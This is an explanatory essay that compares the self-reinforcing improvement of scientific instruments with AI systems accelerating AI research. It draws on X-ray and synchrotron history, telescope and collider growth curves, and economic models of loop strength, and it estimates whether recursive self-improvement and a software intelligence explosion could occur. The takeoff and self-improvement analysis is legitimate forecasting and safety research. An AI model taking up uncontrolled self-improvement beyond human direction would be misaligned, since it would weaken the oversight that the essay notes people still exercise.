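# Where scientific instruments fail as a model of AI accelerating AI research

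## How instruments improve through science, and how AI may improve through AI research

A scientific instrument is a device, such as a telescope, centrifuge or particle accelerator, that researchers use to observe, measure or produce something they otherwise could not. Instruments and science improve each other in a cycle called the *instrument loop*. An instrument reveals a phenomenon, scientists explain it, and engineers use the explanation to build a better instrument.

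Artificial intelligence (AI) now has a similar cycle. AI companies use their current models to write code, run experiments and try out ideas for the next models. In this *AI research loop*, AI systems do research that produces more capable AI systems. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. Some observers expect AI research to become fully automated, while others see a mundane extension of the software tools that programmers have always used.

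For about four centuries, tools have helped people make better tools, and no instrument has yet set off runaway improvement. Forecasters can use this history as evidence about AI only to the extent that AI improves through AI research in the same way that instruments improve through science.

### X-rays, from a glass tube to a laser

In late 1895 the German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was passing electricity through an evacuated glass tube, then ordinary laboratory equipment, when he noticed rays that went through paper, wood and flesh. He called them X-rays. Doctors began using them within months, though nobody knew what they were.

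The explanation took seventeen years. In 1912 Max von Laue, Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping sent X-rays through a crystal and recorded a pattern of spots. The pattern came from diffraction: waves that scatter off evenly spaced layers of atoms reinforce one another in some directions and cancel in others. So X-rays were waves, and crystals were regular stacks of atoms. William Bragg and his son Lawrence worked with a simple rule for the pattern,

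nλ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d the distance between layers of atoms, θ the angle between the ray and the layers, and n a whole number. Anyone who knows d can measure θ and calculate λ; anyone who knows λ can calculate d. In 1913 the Braggs built an X-ray spectrometer, which uses a crystal to sort X-rays by wavelength. That is one full turn of the loop. The tube revealed the rays, diffraction explained them, and the explanation became a new instrument.

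The next step came from a different part of physics. Robinson, in *History of Synchrotron Radiation*, traces it to the 1890s, when Joseph Larmor and Alfred-Marie Liénard calculated how much radiation an electron gives off when it accelerates. For an electron on a circular path, Liénard found that the power lost is proportional to (E/mc²)⁴/R², where E is the electron's energy, mc² its energy at rest and R the radius of the circle. Doubling the energy on the same circle therefore increases the loss sixteenfold. This became a practical problem when physicists planned betatrons, machines that accelerate electrons around a ring and steer them into a target to make intense X-rays. The designers saw the radiation as lost energy, and in 1944 Dmitri Ivanenko and Isaak Pomeranchuk calculated that it would limit a betatron's electrons to roughly half a billion electronvolts.

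John Blewett, at General Electric's research laboratory in Schenectady, New York, searched for radiation from the electrons in a new 100-million-electronvolt betatron. He looked at radio and microwave frequencies. The theory Julian Schwinger was then working out predicted that most of the radiation would be in or near visible light, which the machine's opaque tube would have blocked. The electrons' orbit did shrink, as it should if they were losing energy, and Blewett (1998), in *Synchrotron Radiation*, dates his first observation of the effect to 1945. Robinson writes that Blewett's colleagues were unpersuaded because someone had proposed another explanation for the shrinkage.

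Herb Pollock's group at the same laboratory saw the light itself on 24 April 1947. The group had built a 70-million-electronvolt synchrotron, an accelerator that keeps its driving voltage in step with the electrons, and had given it a transparent tube. A technician using a mirror to check for sparks saw a bright arc instead. It was bluish-white, according to the website of the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr). An earlier synchrotron at Malvern in England had no transparent tube, so its operators had not seen the light.

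For years afterwards, scientists who wanted this light had to use accelerators built for other purposes. Two physicists got a two-week run on Cornell's synchrotron in 1956. In 1961 the US National Bureau of Standards started the first regular programme, on a machine that was no longer useful for nuclear physics. In theory, the peak of the light moves to higher photon energy in proportion to E³/R, so a higher-energy accelerator would give X-rays. In 1964 a Hamburg synchrotron with more than eighty times the energy of the Schenectady machine produced them. In 1974 a Tokyo group began commissioning a small ring that historians generally count as the first machine designed from the start to produce the radiation. Experiments on a much larger purpose-built ring began at Daresbury, England, in 1981.

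By then users wanted brightness more than total light. A source is brighter if it emits more light of a given colour from a smaller area into a narrower cone, and crystallographers with tiny crystals needed a lot of brightness. Lenses and mirrors can't increase it, because squeezing a beam makes it spread faster, so the electron beam itself had to improve. Renate Chasman and Kenneth Green, at Brookhaven in New York, designed an arrangement of magnets that kept the electron beam tight. Klaus Halbach, at Berkeley, built a practical undulator, a row of alternating magnets that shakes the electrons so that the light from successive bends adds up. A very long undulator placed after a long straight accelerator can produce an X-ray laser. Robinson's history ends with a proposal for one at SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, which produced its first laser light in 2009.

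This is one of the best examples of the instrument loop, but it is less tidy than the definition. The loop did close, though much of it depended on other people's projects. Very little of what X-rays revealed between 1913 and 1947 went into the synchrotron. Accelerator builders made that machine for their own purposes, and X-ray scientists came to use it later, as guests. Even the undulator goes back to theoretical work by Vitaly Ginzburg in 1947, more than thirty years before Halbach's version.

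Science as a whole improves instruments, but a particular instrument may gain little from the research it contributes to. Shinn and Joerges (2002), in *The transverse science and technology culture*, describe the career of Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia who developed the modern ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins samples at enormous speed. His first versions ran on air turbines. He gave the machine a flexible drive shaft, then put the rotor in a vacuum to eliminate air friction, then suspended and spun it with magnets. Medical researchers used the result to study bacteria and viruses, and the Manhattan Project tested it for separating isotopes. The improvements came from mechanics, vacuum technique and magnetism, and nothing in this account suggests that the virus research made the next centrifuge any faster.

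### The same stages in AI research

The models in question are large neural networks, programs that get their abilities from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Training is expensive, and much AI research consists of finding better ways to do it. With AI doing some of the work, the cycle goes like this:

1. A model proposes a change, for instance to the training procedure or to the data.
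2. The model writes the code for an experiment, runs it and analyses the result.
3. If the change passes its test, researchers add it to the training method.
4. The company trains a stronger model with the better method, and the stronger model goes to work on step 1.

*Experimental compute* is the computing power used in step 2, as distinct from the computing power used to train or run a released model. A shortage of it can hold up everything else. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little training computation it takes to reach a given level of capability, and it is a common measure of the gains from step 3.

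In comparison with the X-ray case, step 2 corresponds to observation and step 4 to the new instrument. Step 3 fits worst. Accelerator designers could use Schwinger's theory to calculate what a bigger ring would produce, whereas a training method only has to score higher and may be adopted even if nobody can explain why it works. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes this change in practice in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"). Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", an early design for a self-improving program, was to rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Today's researchers no longer require a proof and instead test the change and keep it if it performs better. Still, people have often used instruments without an explanation too, as doctors did when they X-rayed broken bones before 1912.

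Small versions of the cycle already run with little help. In July 2026 the start-up Weco reported that it had let one AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, rewrite the code of another for eight days. The rewritten agent beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. The survey article *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 虎嗅网, 2026) counts seven separate improvements in that run, all to the software around the model rather than the model itself. It also describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) edited its own parameters. Its score on unseen mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, with gains in eight consecutive rounds. Smaller models either did not improve or were damaged by the same treatment.

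At the large companies, the cycle is bigger and still involves people. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that by May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. At Google, according to 虎嗅网, AI writes over 75% of production code, yet only 11.9% of proposed code changes went through with very little human interaction. The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

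The closest outside look at whether AI assistance is making AI improve faster comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of two varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can do little to narrow it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. AI is probably helping to speed up its own improvement at Anthropic, but it is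 much less clear how much each improvement speeds up the next.

### Good's argument, and what counts as recursive

The idea that such a loop might run away predates these systems. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

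Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies that it could design better machines, but an intelligence explosion doesn't follow from that alone. Good treats design as if it were purely a matter of thinking, but a better machine can require much else, as the X-ray laser did. He also doesn't establish how large each improvement would be. Even if every machine designed a better successor, the gains might shrink from one generation to the next, and a process that feeds on itself keeps speeding up only if the gains are large enough.

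Good's successors use the term *recursive self-improvement* for AI improving AI so that the improved system is better at making the next improvement. An agent that learns to fix more software bugs has merely improved, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 points out. The improvement starts to become recursive if the agent changes its own tools so that its next round of work on itself goes better. The change also has to last. 虎嗅网 excludes cases where a model gets a better answer by spending more computation on one question, since the next user gets the same model as before.

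Some authors define recursive self-improvement more strictly. AISI notes that the term often means full automation, with no human intervention, and uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of work to AI that falls short of this. Recursive self-improvement has begun on a small scale under the looser definition, but not under the stricter one. No scientific instrument has come close to meeting the stricter definition, because people have done the explaining and designing at every stage from Röntgen onwards.

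### Software, chip design and chip production

So far "the AI research loop" has meant better software, but AI also depends on chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI could contribute to its own progress. In the software loop, AI develops better training algorithms, data and ways of using a finished model. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print their circuits). In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories.

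Separating the three loops matters for the comparison with instruments because they depend on the physical world to different degrees. A software improvement can go into use as soon as someone has tested it. Chip production is construction work, and automating it would take robots that can do the whole job. Forethought counts chip technology as "virtual", along with software, which seems generous because someone has to manufacture a new design and measure how it performs. ASML's printing machines, which project circuit patterns with ultraviolet light, are themselves very demanding optical instruments, so the AI research loop includes an instrument loop at this stage.

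AI is already used in chip design. OpenAI reports gains of up to about 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area, according to 虎嗅网. These gains are useful but modest compared with the hopes for this feedback loop. Forethought itself cautions that a feedback loop can exist without producing any acceleration.

### Where the comparison comes from

Historians and economists worked out the instrument side of this comparison long before it was applied to AI. In 1983 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, gave a lecture called "Of Sealing Wax and String" about the unsung makers of apparatus "with brains in their fingertips" who often brought about major breakthroughs. *Derek J. de Solla Price*, Silvio Bedini's obituary for the Society for the History of Technology, adds that Price came to see the instrument tradition as a link between science and technology. Price wanted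 to give apparatus more credit than it gets in the usual picture, where theory leads and apparatus follows.

Price described one half of the instrument loop, and Nathan Rosenberg, an economist at Stanford, described the other, in which science produces new instruments. *Scientific instrumentation and university research* (Rosenberg, 1994), first published in 1992, argued that new instruments are a central and neglected result of basic research in universities. In his view, the economic benefits of work in one discipline have commonly come through instruments and their later uses. *The Economic Impact of Scientific Instrumentation Developed in Academic Laboratories* (Rosenberg, 2009) traces how instruments spread from one discipline to another, from academic laboratories into industry, and from industry to the wider research community.

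The third ingredient is an idea from the economist Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn. He called double-cross hybridization, a way of crossing inbred lines, "the invention of a method of inventing". Breeders could use it to produce many varieties, each suited to a different locality.

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, applied the phrase to AI. They sort technologies by two criteria, whether they are useful across many sectors and whether they change how people invent. Industrial robots meet neither. Brain-scan software changes how people do research, but only in one field. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might meet both, and their leading example is Atomwise, a firm that uses it to predict which molecules could become drugs. Their historical parallel is optical lenses. Lenses were directly useful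 in spectacles, they write, but had a larger effect through microscopes and telescopes, which opened new fields of inquiry.

The seventeenth-century date given for the invention of lenses is right for telescopes and roughly right for microscopes, but about three hundred years too late for spectacles. The error is minor, but correcting it shows that craftsmen ground lenses for centuries before anyone had a telescope, so a technology can have the makings of a method of invention long before it becomes one.

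A larger gap between this literature and the question about AI is that the products of a method of inventing need not improve the method. Hybridization gave farmers better corn, but the corn did not improve hybridization, and any drugs that Atomwise's networks may find will not train better networks. Cockburn and colleagues were writing about AI as a tool for other sciences. They do mention that general-purpose technologies keep improving as the sectors that use them innovate, but a model doing the research that produces its own successor is a further step. Neither corn nor spectacles offers a precedent for that step, though the X-ray case comes closer.

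People have good reasons to compare AI with scientific instruments. AI is already a research tool, so earlier tools are a natural place to look for how a powerful new one affects the pace of discovery. The history of instruments is also long, well dated and public, while the evidence about AI research covers only a few years and is mostly held privately by companies. People who expect AI to transform science can cite the microscope, and people who doubt an intelligence explosion can argue that self-improving tools have existed for centuries and that each new generation still took years of work.

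The comparison could break down in several places. Each improvement may contribute more to the next in AI research than it did with instruments. Instruments extend what people can observe, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. Scientists have always chosen what to study with their instruments, but AI systems may come to choose their own questions. A technician at Schenectady discovered synchrotron light while looking for sparks, and it is uncertain whether AI research depends on luck to the same degree. A synchrotron takes years to build, while a new training method can be a few lines of code, although testing it still requires access to chips. Finally, if a telescope shows nonexistent moons, its observations will eventually conflict with those of other telescopes, whereas the score used to certify a better AI model comes from a test written by people or other models.

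## How strong a feedback loop must be to speed itself up

A feedback loop can slow down even when each improvement helps produce the next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, the resulting four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer because the number of papers required triples while the number of researchers only doubles.

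Suppose instead that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, so the first takes two papers, the second three, and the third four and a half. The waits are now two months, one and a half months, and a little over one month. They shrink fast enough that their total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

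### The threshold

Economists describe this contest with *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input changes by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more researchers make 0.6% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.6.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level that a technology has reached; for AI, they use algorithmic efficiency. The speed at which A improves, dA/dt, depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on A itself:

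dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, because people who do research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if researchers find the easiest ideas first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains these as the "stepping-on-toes" and "fishing-out" effects.

The whole exponent on A, which is 1−β, is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to the level already reached. As long as A affects research in no other way, this is the *loop strength*, s. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

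g = c · L^λ · A^(s−1)

If the number of researchers stays the same and A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(s−1). Growth therefore slows if s is below one, continues at the same rate if s is one, and speeds up if s is above one.

| Loop strength | Growth rate after one doubling (start = 1) | Growth rate after eight doublings | Course with fixed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.06 | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
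| 1 | 1 | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 1.15 | 3.0 | Growth keeps speeding up |

The bottom row is *self-sustaining acceleration*, which is growth that keeps speeding up while outside inputs such as people and computers stay fixed. It requires a loop strength above one.

A loop's strength doesn't by itself determine its speed, though the two are easy to confuse. A technology with a strength of 0.5 eventually improves with the square of time, which can add up to a lot of progress. With a strength of 1.2, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time, but that takes 250 years if growth starts at 2% a year. Ord isn't sure that anybody in the field believes progress would actually become infinite. A real process would hit some limit first, and its strength would drop below one before it got there.

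### Loops with several steps

Most loops have more than one step. If 1% more of one thing brings 0.7% more of a second, and 1% more of the second brings 0.7% more of a third, then 1% more of the first brings 0.49% more of the third. The strength of a path is therefore the product of the elasticities of its steps. If the level already reached affects new improvements by several paths, the strength of the loop is the sum of the strengths of those paths.

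The instrument loop has at least four steps: observation, explanation, design and construction. Nobody has measured the elasticity of these steps, but if each were 0.7, for illustration, the path would have a strength of 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The loop as a whole can therefore be weak even when every step is fairly strong. If this were the only path, each doubling in performance would cut the growth rate by about 40%.

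A long chain can still be strong, since four steps with an elasticity of 1.1 each would multiply to 1.46. But a single step with an elasticity of zero makes the whole product zero. Virus research apparently did nothing for Jesse Beams's next centrifuge, which would make the product for that chain zero, however productive the biologists were.

For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues begin with two paths. In the direct path, which is the one in Jones's model, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. The other is the AI research loop, in which better algorithms lead to more capable models, which in turn help find better algorithms. This loop has few steps, but a shortage of other inputs can weaken it. People, data and experimental compute may all be *complements* to AI capability, meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

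They also show how AI progress could surge and then stall. Suppose that training a model has two necessary parts, each accounting for half the cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that part free, training would become only twice as efficient. However strong the loop was at first, it would weaken as the other part came to make up most of the cost. A measurement of loop strength therefore applies only to the time when it is made.

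### Four centuries of telescopes

Of all scientific instruments, telescopes have the longest record of performance. The usual measure is aperture, the diameter of the main lens or mirror. *The Historical Growth of Telescope Aperture* (Racine, 2003) lists dates and apertures for 177 optical telescopes, a few of them still being planned at the time. From Galileo onwards, aperture doubled about every fifty years.

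This figure depended surprisingly little on the technology. The simple lenses of the seventeenth century at first doubled in size every 25 years, a rate that would have given astronomers 100-metre telescopes by 1900. But a simple lens bends each colour differently, and the only remedy was to make the telescope about 150 times as long as the lens was wide, so the tubes became unmanageable. Compound lenses, which corrected the colours, began about four times smaller and then doubled every 45 years until 1897. The largest reflecting telescopes, which use mirrors, doubled every 48 years.

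This steady average included long pauses. *The Era of Extremely Large Optical Telescopes* (2026) describes the 5-metre Hale telescope of 1948, in California, as the largest effective telescope for 45 years. A 6-metre Soviet telescope was bigger, but needed a new mirror before it worked properly. The Keck telescope in Hawaii, with a 10-metre mirror made of segments, surpassed the Hale in 1993.

Telescopes also took more people and money to build over time. According to Racine, an individual could build the world's biggest telescope in the 1700s, a small team could in the 1800s, and it took a large institution in the 1900s. For reflectors just below the record size, the doubling time shortened after 1950 and may have been as low as twenty years by 2000. Racine tentatively attributes this to institutions, and later countries, pooling their resources.

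*Exploring the trade-space of distributed aperture telescopes for faint-object spectroscopy* (Grosson, Lokhorst and McConnachie, 2026) gives the costs of building larger telescopes. For telescopes with a single mirror, cost rises with aperture to the power of 2.5, so doubling the aperture makes a telescope nearly six times as expensive. With segmented mirrors the power is about 2, so doubling the aperture quadruples the cost. In 2025 dollars, one Keck telescope cost $283 million, and the 39-metre Extremely Large Telescope, due in 2029, will cost about $1.65 billion, almost six times as much. Racine's four-century trend for record-holding reflectors would give an aperture of roughly 15 metres in 2029, so the new telescope will be far ahead of the trend if it opens on time.

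### Six decades of accelerators, and a slowdown

Particle accelerators improved much faster. In 1932 the first practical cyclotron, 32 centimetres across, accelerated protons to 1.22 million electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), nine kilometres across, accelerates them to 6.5 trillion, about five million times as much. Zimmermann (2018), in *Future Colliders for Particle Physics*, attributes a factor of 100 to 1,000 to better technology and the rest to size.

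Physicists show this history on the Livingston plot, a chart of accelerator energy against time. *High Energy Colliders* reports a 33-fold increase per decade on this plot, sustained over six decades. That figure depends on an unusual unit. Symmetry's *Livingston plot* explains, in a correction to its version of the chart, that each collider is plotted at the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collision with a proton at rest. This equivalent energy rises with the square of the collision energy, so the LHC, with a design energy of 7 trillion electronvolts per beam, appears at about 100,000 trillion electronvolts.

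*Modern and Future Colliders* (Shiltsev and Zimmermann, 2020) shows that collision energy in colliders rose about tenfold per decade until the early 1990s, when growth slowed. The Tevatron, near Chicago, started in 1987 and the LHC in 2009. At the old rate, collision energy would have risen about 160-fold in those 22 years, but it rose less than sevenfold. *High energy particle colliders* (Shiltsev, 2012) reports that nine colliders were operating in the early 1990s and five two decades later.

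Accelerator technology kept improving. Zimmermann estimates that the cost per unit of collision energy fell by a factor of 200 between a CERN machine of 1959 and the LHC. But collision energy grew faster than unit costs fell, so total costs rose. *Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) puts the LHC at about $10 billion in the prices of the time, and uses that figure to measure what the whole world can afford. Space telescopes have also become more expensive. *What can Space Resources do for Astronomy and Planetary Science?* (2016) reports that the cost of leading X-ray observatories rose about twentyfold in thirty years, or 10% a year, while the US economy grew by about 2% a year.

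### Reading loop strength off a growth curve

These curves do contain some information about loop strength. In Jones's model, if performance grows at a steady rate while research effort rises, then

s = 1 − λ × (growth rate of effort ÷ growth rate of performance).

If effort is growing but the growth rate stays constant, the loop strength s is below one. Telescope aperture doubled about eight times between Galileo's 37-millimetre lens and Keck. With a loop strength of 1.2 and no increase in effort, the doubling time would have fallen from fifty years to about seventeen over that period, and increasing effort should have shortened it further. The doubling time for record-holding telescopes showed no such fall, which is decent evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. The collider record also counts against it, because progress slowed even as budgets grew.

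It is harder to say how far below one the loop's strength is. At the illustrative strength of 0.24, if λ is one, effort needs to grow by only about 1% a year to keep aperture doubling every fifty years. Telescope-building has very probably expanded faster than that, but nobody has a four-century series for research effort. Construction budgets are a poor substitute because they mostly pay for glass, steel and concrete, and only partly for finding out how to build better telescopes. Improvements also come from outside the loop. For example, segmented mirrors became practical because of computer control, and computers were invented outside astronomy.

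The strength of a feedback loop depends on how a technology's growth rate responds to the level it has reached, so faster growth isn't evidence of a stronger loop. Racine estimates that accelerators improved about seven times as fast as telescopes, but a technology can improve quickly even while its growth is slowing. Racine suggests that larger collaborations may explain the difference. Papers in high-energy physics have ten to twenty times as many authors as papers in astronomy.

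The flattening of the collider curve is just as hard to interpret. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have had about twenty times the Tevatron's collision energy. If it had been built, the curve would look much less flat, though the underlying physics would be the same. A curve can also flatten because researchers start to pursue a different quantity. Many physicists stopped pursuing higher energies and built electron colliders with lower energies but far more collisions, to study rare events. Over fifty years, luminosity, the collision rate per unit of target area, rose more than a millionfold.

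The ideal case would be an instrument that improved while its size, staff and funding stayed the same. The linear accelerator at Stanford comes close in one respect, since its length stayed at three kilometres. Shiltsev recounts that its beam energy roughly tripled in thirty years, but this was partly because engineers installed four times as many power sources, so its inputs grew too.

*Big and Small* (2010) notes that each type of accelerator on the Livingston plot improved exponentially until it reached a ceiling, and then a new type took over. The smooth long-run curve is the outline of these shorter ones. Someone who measured loop strength within a single type, midway through its rise, could have got almost any answer.

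### The threshold for AI research

AI developers have better data on their inputs than historians of the telescope, though they publish little of it. Cunningham and colleagues use what is available to estimate whether the AI research loop has crossed the threshold. They combine researchers, AI labour and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort, and rearrange the condition so that three numbers, multiplied together, must exceed one:

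- The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, when efficiency is growing steadily.
- The *research response* is the elasticity of research effort with respect to the capability of the models.
- The *capability response* is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency.

The direct path still contributes. If its strength is d, the path through the models has to supply more than the remaining 1−d. Dividing both sides of this condition by 1−d includes the direct path in the return to research.

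They use a value of 1 for the return to research because algorithmic efficiency triples each year, according to a 2024 estimate, and the number of researchers and the stock of chips each grow at roughly the same rate. They use 6.5 for the capability response, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Doubling training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points on this index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency produces the same gain.

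They have almost no evidence for the research response, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to speed itself up. The threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index makes research about 15% more productive. A doubling in efficiency adds 4.5 points, and 4.5 gains of 15% roughly double research effort. With a return of one, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last, so it takes just as long. If each point adds more than 15%, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

 

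For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these assumptions, the company would have crossed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about half, and the next doubling takes longer. A loop below the threshold can still add speed, so this is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models at about twice its earlier pace.

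### How firm the 15% and the 9% are

Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough, and small changes to it can reverse the conclusion. They list a more recent estimate in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that replaces the threefold figure, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

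The 9% figure rests on the fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate because engineers reported it themselves. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Even if engineers work faster, research may not speed up as much, because it also needs chips and waiting time.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from doubtfully useful to indispensable for engineers. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be above the threshold. The authors think the response is rising. The average is therefore weak evidence of how strong the loop is now, and even weaker evidence of how strong it will be after a few more models.

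Spending offers a second way to estimate the research response. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates how much they contribute at the margin. Multiplying that share by 0.15 to 0.3, an estimate of how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one, gives the research response. At the high end of that range, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At the low end, it would have to spend essentially the whole budget. No laboratory publishes this share, but it was probably small until recently, so this method also suggests a loop below the threshold. The 0.15 to 0.3 estimate dates from 2023, however.

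The capability response looks like the firmest of the three numbers, but it depends on treating better algorithms as equivalent to more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been larger for big training runs than for small ones, a result that Cunningham and colleagues take seriously. In an extreme case, new algorithms would help only while computing power kept growing, so a loop that looks strong in today's data would weaken as soon as that growth stopped. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they were working at large scales, and they might find others if computing power stopped growing.

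One direct test of AI labour is discouraging for now. METR had AI agents work on speeding up the training of a small language model and compared the results with what human contributors achieved for the same money. The agents found cheap improvements at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on people continued to produce improvements.

All these figures leave out the money that better AI brings in. An AI company can sell its models and buy more chips with the proceeds, which adds further paths to the loop. Colliders have no such path because they serve only fundamental physics. A government has to decide each time whether to pay for the next one. Historically, telescope and collider budgets came largely from outside the loop, while some of the growth in AI budgets comes from inside it, although investors still provide much of the money.

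### If AI did all the research

Forethought asks whether progress would accelerate through software alone at a later stage, when AI does all the work of AI research and the hardware stays fixed. In Jones's model, labour (L) is then computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A), so doubling A also doubles L. Ord shows that this raises the exponent on A from 1−β to 1+λ−β. The exponent is above one whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently when λ/β exceeds one.

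This ratio is again the return to research, which Eth and Davidson define as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Under full automation, the workforce grows in step with the software, so the calibration no longer needs the research response, its most uncertain number. Whether the loop speeds itself up then depends on the return to research. If that return is exactly one, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a fully automated loop would be right at the threshold.

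Eth and Davidson collect estimates of the return from several fields. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing AI, and 1.1 and 3.5 for two older kinds of problem-solving software. Because these figures mostly cover efficiency, Eth and Davidson adjust them upwards for new abilities and for improvements made after training, and arrive at about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because all this progress happened while computing power was growing, and researchers with fixed hardware could run fewer or smaller experiments.

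The two adjustments are judgements, and each correction, upward or downward, could be as large as a factor of two. The data are also limited. Most of the estimates use the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort, and the image-recognition figure measures the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. The final range extends as far above one as below it, in proportional terms, so it leaves open whether the feedback loop would speed itself up. Eth and Davidson consider software-only acceleration "at least decently likely", which is a little more than their numbers support.

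Progress would differ greatly between the two ends of the range. Suppose software doubles in one month when full automation arrives. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. With a return of 3, which is above the final range but within the earlier one, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

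The same measure is even higher for computer chips. Davidson has estimated a historical return of about seven for computing hardware in general and about five for the graphics chips used in AI. Yet chips never set off a runaway process. A return of five is compatible with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, which gives a loop strength of 0.8 when people do the research. Chips helped engineers design better chips, but a chip twice as fast didn't double the number of engineers. The same has been true of instruments throughout their history. However well research on telescopes paid off, a bigger telescope didn't proportionally increase the number of telescope designers.

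Even a loop strength above one doesn't guarantee the vertical takeoff seen in the simplest equations. Ord points out that those equations treat feedback as instantaneous, but each improvement takes time to go around the loop before it can contribute to the next. If this *generation time* has a fixed minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each gain is. It could still grow faster than exponentially, so a minimum generation time doesn't rule out very rapid progress.

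Training each generation of the largest AI models currently takes months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can shorten this time. If training became thirty times as efficient, a company could use a factor of ten to build a stronger model and the remaining factor of three to cut a two-month training run to about three weeks.

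## Instruments extend observation while AI can do the reasoning

In the X-ray case, people did nearly everything except the observing. A photographic plate recorded Laue's spots, but people had to think of sending the rays through a crystal and realise that the spots showed X-rays were waves, and the Braggs had to use that explanation to build a spectrometer. A brighter tube would have shortened the exposures but would not have sped up any of that thinking.

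AI can do the reasoning that instruments leave to people. A language model can propose an experiment, interpret the result, suggest a theory and design the next version of a program. It can therefore help with every stage of research that consists of thinking, though researchers still have to wait for physical stages such as a training run.

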